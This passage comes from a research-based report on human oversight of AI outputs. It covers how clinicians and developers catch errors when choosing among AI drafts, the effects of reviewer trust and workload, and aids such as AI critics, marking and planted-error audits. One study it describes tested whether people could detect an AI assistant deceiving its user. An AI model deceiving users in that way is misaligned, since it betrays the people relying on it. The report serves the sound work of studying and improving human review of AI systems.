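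Half the workers had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. This made them accept more wrong figures, but also reject fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was therefore slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for age, attitudes and other factors. The extra work seems to have made people more willing to accept an answer without making them less accurate overall, which is still a problem if accepting a wrong figure does more harm than rejecting a correct one.

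Picking draft A usually takes the same effort as picking draft B, so this bias shouldn't favour the faulty one. It could matter a great deal when the reviewer can also reject every draft. If a clinician would then have to write the summary by hand, they have a reason to decide that one of the drafts is good enough.

Workers' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than their age, sex or ethnicity did. About 1,200 of them had answered questions about AI a week earlier. Those who viewed it favourably accepted more wrong figures. Sceptics were more accurate, although they rejected more correct figures. The researchers did not assign people their attitudes, so something else about the sceptics may explain part of the difference.

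Workers whose first three figures from the supposed AI were all correct did about as well on the rest as workers whose first three were all wrong. Three figures may be too few to change workers' opinion of the AI, so this result may not apply to a clinician who has read good drafts for months. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers also had no clear effect.

Being able to see the mistake helped workers most. They caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit or similar slip, 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, and 31% of those that were wrong only under the reporting rules. They spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the others, but practice could explain the difference as easily as fatigue. Beck and colleagues did not record the order of the later tables, and they say the task may have been too short for fatigue to show.

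### Deferring when you don't know

A reviewer can work well with an AI system without examining its reasoning, by answering the questions they know and accepting the system's answers to the rest. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, suspect that this partly explains a well-known 2022 result, in which people who consulted a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone.

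They reanalysed the transcripts of that experiment. On questions of factual knowledge, people who ended up with the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. Accuracy was highest among people who had sent none. If cross-examining the model had exposed its mistakes, longer conversations should have helped. The researchers found no such pattern for questions about long stories that people didn't have time to read, where prior knowledge would have been little use. But they inferred people's strategy from the transcripts rather than observing it directly. People also ask more about questions they find hard, which could explain why those who answered wrongly had sent more messages.

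Suppose a model answers 75% of questions correctly, and a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions, spread evenly over those the model gets right and wrong. If the person answers those and defers to the model on the rest, together they get 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75, or 80%, right. Now suppose a better model answers 95% correctly, including everything the person knows. The same strategy scores 95%. The person is as careful as before but catches none of the model's errors, because they don't know the answers to the questions it gets wrong.

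A clinician can choose among drafts in the same way, rejecting those that contradict what they remember and trusting the rest. The detection rate is then the share of errors that concern things the clinician already knows. Extra drafts don't increase that share unless a disagreement between them prompts the clinician to look something up.

Looking things up doesn't always make people more accurate than the model they are checking. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants saw an answer by GPT-4, a 2023 model that was right on 75% of these questions, and were aware that the model was usually but not always right. After researching each question online for about 20 minutes, they were right on about 74% of questions, so they would have done just as well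 by accepting every answer.

Participants became more confident in the model's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat in telling them apart. But several participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model and took that as support. One group also received research questions written by the same model, but did no better. Experts judged that only 39% of the questions suggested for wrong answers were likely to lead a layperson towards the truth.

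An earlier experiment by the same researchers was a little closer to selection. Some of its 192 participants saw an AI-written argument for each of the two possible answers, while others only chatted with the model. Those who saw both arguments were right 73% of the time, those who only chatted 69%, and the model alone 75%. Seeing both arguments did not let people beat the model, though it may have stopped them from doing worse than it.

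### What a steady rate of reversals shows

Software companies' records could show whether reviewers cope with more AI output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The average active developer submitted 21.2 code changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The share of changes that undid an earlier change (reverts) did not rise.

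The load on each human reviewer doubled, but people did less of the reviewing, so it doesn't follow that reviewers handled twice the work without missing more. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% of changes to 84%.

A steady rate of reverts is good evidence against a sudden flood of changes that broke something obvious. It says much less about how many errors review caught. If p is the share of changes with a defect, d the chance that review stops a defect, and r the chance that somebody later notices it and reverts the change, then

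share of changes reverted = p × (1 − d) × r.

Suppose 10% of AI-generated changes are faulty (p), reviewers catch 60% of the faulty ones (d), and developers later revert 50% of those that reviewers miss (r). Developers then revert 2% of all generated changes. If better AI halves p to 5% but d falls to 20%, the revert rate is still 2%, even though review has become much weaker.

Reverts also miss defects that nobody has found yet, code that works but is hard to maintain, and defects that developers fix with a new change. Bug-fixing changes rose faster than changes overall, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the bugs were in new AI-written code or had been there for years. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a fix than with a new feature, which is mildly reassuring.

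In the company's records, changes labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. If reviewers had simply trusted the AI, they would have commented less and approved faster. Their growing workload is a likelier reason why so many changes went through without comment.

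*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar decline across 224 organisations. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on changes with no trace of AI. Trust in AI can't easily explain the decline on changes with no trace of AI, although some of them may have included AI-generated code that left no trace. Fewer comments could also mean that the code had improved.

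### Telling the causes apart

None of the studies described here measured fatigue in best-of-n selection. Ordinary work records are unlikely to isolate its effect, because other factors tend to change at the same time. He et al. studied a company where, within about a year, the models improved, developers became used to them and each reviewer's load doubled.

An experiment could separate the effects of fatigue, rare errors and reliance on the generator. Researchers could test for fatigue by planting the same errors early and late in a session. They could test the effect of rarity by varying how many drafts contain a planted error, and the effect of reliance by telling some reviewers that a junior colleague wrote the drafts.

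Such an experiment would be slow because the errors are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 75% in the morning to 65% in the afternoon, researchers would need about 330 planted errors in each half of the day. If 2% of drafts contain a planted error, that is 33,000 drafts, or 330 working days for a clinician who reads 100 a day. Planting errors in 20% of drafts would cut this to 33 days, but the errors would no longer be rare.

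## Designs for human selection and what each catches

A better design can make comparing drafts more reliable, or help people catch an omission that comparison can't reveal because every draft shares it, such as the missing penicillin allergy. Few researchers have tested these designs on people choosing among AI outputs, so most of the evidence comes from people checking one output at a time.

### A reject option

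A reject option matters when every draft is faulty. Suppose two drafts both omit the patient's allergy, and the clinician has a 25% chance of noticing. If the clinician has to pick one, the omission gets through every time. If the clinician can reject both, it gets through 75% of the time. The option lets clinicians act on an omission they notice but doesn't make them more likely to notice it.

The closest test on people is an experiment by Xu and colleagues. Participants could ignore the AI's two suggestions, and they sometimes gave the right answer when both were wrong. No participants had to pick one of the suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much being able to ignore them helped.

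People also might not use the option to refuse. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), programmers could decline to review an AI-written answer but did so for only 4% of tasks, usually because the text wasn't in English or the task was broken. Refusing should also take no more effort than accepting, since Beck's online workers accepted more wrong figures when they had to type a correction for each one they rejected. The main drawback of a refusal is that somebody then has to write the summary.

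### Checking against the source before comparing

A clinician who checks a draft against the recording before seeing the other drafts can catch an error that all the drafts share, because the recording doesn't contain it. Draper and colleagues used this method, comparing each scribe's summary with a checked transcript. If they had only compared the seven summaries with each other, they could not have found a detail that all seven left out.

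Some evidence suggests that judges do better if they form their own answer first. Findeis and colleagues had GPT-4o pick the more accurate of two long answers. It was right 63% of the time with a short prompt and 78% with a longer prompt that told it to write its own answer before judging. The prompts also differed in other ways, and the judge was a model rather than a person. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which having people commit to a decision before seeing AI advice reduced over-reliance.

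This design is slow. The acted consultations that Draper and colleagues recorded lasted about seven minutes each, so replaying 25 of them would take a clinician about three hours. Reading a transcript is quicker, but the transcript may contain the same mishearing as the drafts. It takes less work to list the critical facts once, as Fox and colleagues did for AI judges, and check every draft against that list.

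A list directs attention only to the items on it. In another part of their study, Xu and colleagues had a model break hard questions into smaller ones and send people the parts it was unsure of. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long stories but lowered it by about 42 points on graduate-level science. It made no difference on judging whether an AI assistant was deceiving its user. The model had divided the conversation by topic, such as gardening advice, and none of its questions concerned deception.

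### Marking differences and likely errors

Software that marks where drafts disagree should help people catch errors that differ between drafts, but not errors that all the drafts share. The closest work on such tools, *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale* (2024), describes people, including doctors, comparing tens or hundreds of AI responses in chat windows and spreadsheets. An interface built for comparison made the responses easier to understand, but that does not necessarily mean people caught more errors.

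Contradictions within a single answer are a related cue. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that 3 of 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, compared with none of 12 for correct answers. One stated that Brazil has more than two thirds of South America's population, then gave figures of 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. In this small set, every answer with a contradiction was wrong, but so were 9 of the 21 answers without one.

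Marking likely errors is a stronger intervention, and one field experiment has measured its effect and its drawbacks. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that researchers from MIT and Accenture, a consulting firm, asked Accenture's research staff to write two executive summaries of company profiles from ChatGPT drafts. The 140 participants (Chakraborty, 2024, *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*) had 70 hours and could use any source.

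One group saw plain text. Another saw possible errors marked in orange and, below the draft, a blue list of prompt material that the draft had left out. The last group saw the same orange marks and blue list, plus purple marks on text that was probably correct.

| | No marks | Errors and omissions marked | Correct text marked too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first task | – | not significant | 43% |
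| Extra time, second task | – | not significant | 61% |

People working without marks also missed more of the wrong content, by 31% in the first task and 10% in the second. Marking correct text added a lot of time and had no visible benefit, so a tool for reviewers should probably mark only what needs attention.

Even with the missing material listed on the page, people detected only about half of the omissions. The marks were also better than a real tool might produce, because the researchers made them partly by hand. The researchers deliberately left some errors unmarked, but the article doesn't report how many of those each group found, which would show whether marks draw attention away from unmarked text. Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* also reports that people who had benefited from the marks were no more likely to say the marks had made them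 more accurate.

Each participant worked from one draft, so the results are evidence about inspecting a draft rather than choosing among several. In selection, marks could help people reject a faulty draft, but they could also make an unmarked draft look safer than it is.

### Drafts from different models or prompts

When the candidates come from different models, an error that would have appeared in all of them may appear in only some. Four of the seven scribes that Draper and colleagues tested added an invented diagnosis to the prostate consultation. If a clinic picks one of the seven at random to write three drafts, and that scribe makes the error either every time or never, there is a 57% chance that all three drafts contain an invented diagnosis. If the clinic instead picks three different scribes at random to write one draft each, the chance falls to 4 in 35, or 11%.

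The clinician still has to choose correctly. In 18 of the 35 possible sets, exactly two of the three drafts would contain an invented diagnosis, so a clinician who went with the majority would choose wrongly about half the time. Different scribes also use different headings and wording, which makes gaps harder to see. Adding a weaker scribe for variety introduces more errors.

Variety helps least with omissions. Litvak found that seven of the 100 errors planted in psychology papers were missed by every AI reviewer, and all seven were omissions. Those systems were checking papers, not writing drafts, but the result suggests that different models can overlook the same gap. Varying the prompt is easier than varying the model, but in the research described earlier, telling one model to use different approaches did not make its maths errors less alike.

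Making a separate transcription for each draft may matter more than using a separate model for each, because no model can restore a word missing from a shared transcript.

### Automatic tests before the human choice

Automatic tests should catch errors that a rule can describe, such as a dose that doesn't match the prescription record. Suppose 20% of drafts are faulty, a test removes 60% of the faulty drafts and no sound ones, and the system replaces the removed drafts. Then 9.1% of the drafts that reach the clinician are faulty. If the clinician notices half of the remaining errors and must choose one of two drafts, 5.0% of the chosen summaries are faulty, compared with 12.0% without the test.

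The errors that pass the test will probably be harder to notice. If the clinician notices only 30% of them, 6.6% of summaries are faulty, so the test is still well worth having.

Numbers are easier to test than words. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, an AI summary changed the description of a patient's narrowed heart valve from "moderate" to "severe", an error that a rule comparing doses would not catch.

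AI systems can check claims that simple rules can't. Findeis and colleagues gave AI judges a tool that split each answer into separate claims and searched the web for support. The tool helped most where the judge had checked answers less carefully. With a short prompt, the judge's score rose from 63% to 81%, but with a longer prompt it rose only from 78% to 80%.

### Fewer drafts, random order and shorter sessions

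Offering two drafts instead of four lets the clinician read each more closely, which should help them catch errors that careful reading can reveal. This claim rests mostly on the earlier arithmetic. It is also consistent with Lee and colleagues' experiment, in which two AI passages improved people's comprehension and adding a third did not help. But with fewer drafts, there is a smaller chance that at least one is sound.

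People can also save attention by reading only the doubtful cases. Jain and colleagues had people and an AI system judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The AI was right on 87.7% of them and the majority human verdict on 80.6%, but people did better than the AI on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. Leaving only those to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

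Xu and colleagues tried the same approach on harder tasks and gained only 0.4 points, too little to distinguish from chance. On the questions about deception, the model's confidence did not indicate whether it was right. A clinic that let its scribe decide which summaries needed reading would risk leaving the scribe's confident mistakes unread.

Random order addresses a different problem: people can favour a particular position, as Lee and colleagues' experiment suggested. Suppose a clinician who sees nothing wrong with either draft picks the first one 70% of the time, and that 30% of one scribe's clean-looking drafts are faulty, compared with 10% of the other's. If the worse scribe always comes first, 24% of these picks are faulty. In random order, 20% are. Random order adds no reading time, but it only spreads the bias evenly between the scribes. Putting the better scribe first would lower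 the share to 16%, but this requires measuring which scribe is better.

The evidence that shorter sessions reduce misses caused by tiredness is weak, because experts reading mammograms found about as many cancers late in a session as early. They also raised more false alarms at the start, so dividing a clinic's day into many short sessions might cause more needless rejections. Letting clinicians take breaks when they want them is an easier first step than a fixed limit on session length.

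### Help from AI critics

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) describes experiments in which William Saunders and colleagues gave people eight AI-written critiques of each summary they evaluated. On summaries by AI models, these people found about 50% more flaws than people without critiques. When a human writer had planted a subtle flaw, critiques raised the share of people who spotted it from 27% to 45%. If people who spot the flaw choose the sound summary over the flawed one, and people who miss it choose at random, the same improvement would raise the share of correct choices from 63.5% to 72.5%.

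In a study of computer code by McAleese and colleagues, programmers planted subtle bugs in AI-written answers and recorded what each bug was. CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code, caught substantially more of these bugs than human reviewers, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each answer. It also reported more nonexistent problems than they did. When reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete or add to them, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, so their main contribution was removing false alarms.

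The same team ran CriticGPT on answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique and found a serious problem 24% of the time. In a separate check without critiques, second reviewers found a serious problem 6% of the time. The difference overstates how much the critiques helped people find problems, because the people with critiques reviewed only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.

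More recent tests show that the form of the help matters. Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of assistance with no assistance on the sentences where their AI was unsure. Only showing people search results and quoted evidence, without the AI's reasoning or verdict, significantly improved overall accuracy. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance.

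Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, with accuracy reaching up to 86%, but made people significantly worse when it was wrong. As people gained practice, their unaided accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. By that later round, evidence alone no longer helped, and showing the AI's full case with its confidence lowered accuracy.

Showing people the case for each side has had mixed results. It made no clear difference in Jain and colleagues' experiment. In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, people who saw an argument for each answer did better on questions the model had got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that analysis in advance. Those people's stated confidence also predicted less reliably whether they were right.

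Critics that invent flaws have a cost in use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that OpenAI's automatic code reviewer deliberately lets some bugs pass in return for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a noisy tool. They weigh a comment by

P × S − V − (1 − P) × F,

where P is the chance that the comment is right, S is what it saves if so, V is the cost of checking it and F is the extra damage of a false alarm. The comment is worth showing if P is above (V + F)/(S + F). If checking costs 1 minute, a false alarm costs 2 more and a correct comment saves 10, P must exceed 25%. If a correct comment prevents harm worth 100 minutes, 3% is enough. A critic of visit summaries should therefore raise doubts about allergies more readily than doubts about style.

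Programmers change their code after 52.7% of the OpenAI reviewer's comments. This rate doesn't measure how many comments are right, since people can ignore a good comment or act on a bad one. It also doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee.

### A second reviewer

If two reviewers each notice an error with probability d, independently, at least one of them notices it with probability

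1 − (1 − d)².

If two people each detect a share d of errors independently, together they catch 1 − (1 − d)² of them, or 75% when d = 50%. This formula overstates the gain when some errors are hard for everybody, as Panko's spreadsheet experiment suggested. The shortfall equals the variance of d across errors. If half the errors have a detection rate of 90% and the other half 10%, the variance is 0.16, so a pair catches 59% of errors instead of 75%.

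Jain and colleagues' raters show a similar loss. Individually they were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority of roughly five raters per sentence was right 80.6% of the time. The majority of five independent raters with the same individual accuracy would be right about 90% of the time.

People may also check less when someone else is checking. Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, found that participants checked an automated system less when they knew a second person was monitoring it too. The experiment concerned monitoring, so applying the result to selection is an inference. If having a partner lowered each reviewer's detection rate from 50% to 30%, the pair would catch 51% of errors, barely more than one reviewer working alone.

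If two people must each choose from the same drafts, they can't remove an error that all the drafts share. The second person would be more useful checking the chosen draft against the source, without knowing what the first had checked. If either person's objection is enough to stop a draft, false alarms also rise. Two independent reviewers who each wrongly object to 10% of sound drafts would together stop 19% of them.

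### Measuring what a design catches

A clinic can find out which errors its reviewers catch by planting some in sets of drafts. It first has to correct the drafts against the source, because an AI draft may already contain errors. It can then use copies of each corrected set to test different abilities.

| Set of drafts | How to make it | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | Leave the corrected drafts alone | False alarms, and how often reviewers refuse every draft |
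| Differing commission error | Change the dose in one draft | How often reviewers identify the wrong dose, and how often they pick that draft |
| Differing omission error | Delete the allergy from one draft | How often reviewers identify the gap, and how often they pick that draft |
| Shared commission error | Put the same wrong dose in every draft | How often reviewers identify the wrong dose, and how often they refuse or correct the drafts |
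| Shared omission error | Delete the allergy from every draft | How often reviewers identify the gap, and how often they refuse or correct the drafts |

Whoever plants an error by deleting an allergy must also remove indirect mentions of it, such as "avoid amoxicillin". Each reviewer should see only one version of a given visit. The test should use old visits or a copy of the system, so no planted dose can reach a patient's record.

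*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests AI reviewers rather than people, but its design is a useful template. For each scientific paper, the researchers made one clean copy and three copies with four errors each, which kept the number of errors per copy realistic. Across the three copies, each type of error appeared once at each of three levels of severity. Severity is also worth recording in studies of people, because the raters studied by Dong and colleagues caught larger errors more often. They caught 29% of AI scores that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four.

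A reviewer can avoid a faulty draft by luck, so reviewers should name the error they found, and identified errors should be counted separately from avoided ones. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that an AI judge can likewise be correct to reject a solution but do so for a reason unrelated to its real flaw. Their collection includes arguments that reach the right verdict on a program but misidentify its error.

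Planted errors can be easier or harder to find than real ones. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), raters judged that 34% of 50 contradictions an AI model had inserted into papers didn't follow smoothly from one sentence to the next, which could make them easier to spot. The bugs that McAleese and colleagues' programmers planted were harder to find than the real ones in their comparison, but a person had already caught those real bugs. A clinic could reduce the problem by reusing real errors from its own scribe, including those found only after somebody had filed the summary.

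Each class of error needs its own detection rate, because an overall rate could hide a complete failure to catch shared omissions. Each class also needs enough planted errors to estimate that rate precisely. If reviewers catch half of 100 planted errors, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. With 30 errors, it is about 18.

Agreement between reviewers is no substitute for measuring how many errors they detect. If two clinicians both pick draft B at every visit and neither notices that the allergy is missing, their detection rate is zero even though they agree every time.

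The rate at which people accept the AI's drafts is equally ambiguous, because two people can have the same rate even if one catches far more faulty drafts. Suppose 20% of drafts are faulty. One clinician rejects 75% of the faulty drafts and 5% of the sound ones, while another rejects 25% of the faulty drafts and 17.5% of the sound ones. Both accept 81% of drafts overall, but 6% of the drafts the first accepts are faulty, compared with 19% for the second.

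### The visit summary redesigned

In the redesigned process, software uses the recording, the prescription record and the patient's chart to propose a short list of critical facts before any draft appears. The clinician corrects the list while the visit is fresh. The corrected list includes "ramipril 5 mg daily" and "allergic to penicillin".

Two different scribes then write drafts from separate transcriptions of the recording. Suppose that, even so, draft A gives the dose as 10 mg, draft B gives 5 mg, and both omit the allergy. The software compares each draft with the list, stops draft A because of the dose, and reports that neither draft mentions penicillin.

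Suppose the software misses both errors, perhaps because draft A contains "two 5 mg tablets daily" and draft B contains "no penicillin prescribed" in the plan. The clinician opens one draft, chosen at random, and checks it against the list before seeing the other. This gives the clinician a second chance to catch the allergy error and, if the draft is A, the dose error. The software then shows the other draft, marks where the two differ and displays the matching words from the transcript, but doesn't indicate which draft is right. The clinician can now easily see that the doses differ, but still needs the list to catch the allergy error.

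The clinician can pick a draft, correct one, or reject both and dictate a summary. Here, the clinician picks B and adds the allergy, which is a correction by inspection. The software rechecks any draft the clinician edits.

| Step | Wrong dose | Missing allergy | What the step rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the critical facts | Sets the standard | Sets the standard | Inference from tests of AI judges |
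| Use two scribes and two transcriptions | May keep the error out of one draft | May keep the omission out of one draft | Inference from studies of shared errors |
| Compare each draft with the list by software | First chance to catch it | First chance to catch it | Inference from tests of AI judges |
| Check one draft before seeing the other | Caught if that draft contains it | Second chance to catch it | Inference from inspection |
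| Compare the drafts, with differences marked | Caught if the drafts differ | Not caught if both omit it | Tests of selection for choosing between drafts; inference for the marks |
| Pick, correct or refuse | Removed if noticed | Removed if noticed | Inference, with partial support from Xu and colleagues |

The direct support for the comparison step comes from Findeis and colleagues, who had people choose between a sound answer and one with planted errors. Their test did not cover errors that both answers contain, and nobody has tested the whole sequence.

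A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how many allergy omissions might still get through. Suppose the allergy is on the list 95% of the time. When it is listed, the software catches 80% of omissions, and the clinician catches 60% of those the software misses. When it isn't listed, the clinician remembers it 25% of the time. About 11% of omissions would then get through, compared with all of them under a forced choice without editing. If the clinician comes to trust the software and catches only 20% of the omissions it misses, the figure rises to 19%.

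Some errors would pass however carefully the clinician followed the steps. If the clinician had entered 10 mg in the prescription record by mistake, the software would stop the correct draft and approve the wrong one. Both drafts might contain an invented "chest clear", and a list of facts to include wouldn't expose it. The patient might never have mentioned the allergy because nobody asked. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* distinguishes this failure from a faulty summary because its remedy is a better conversation with the patient.
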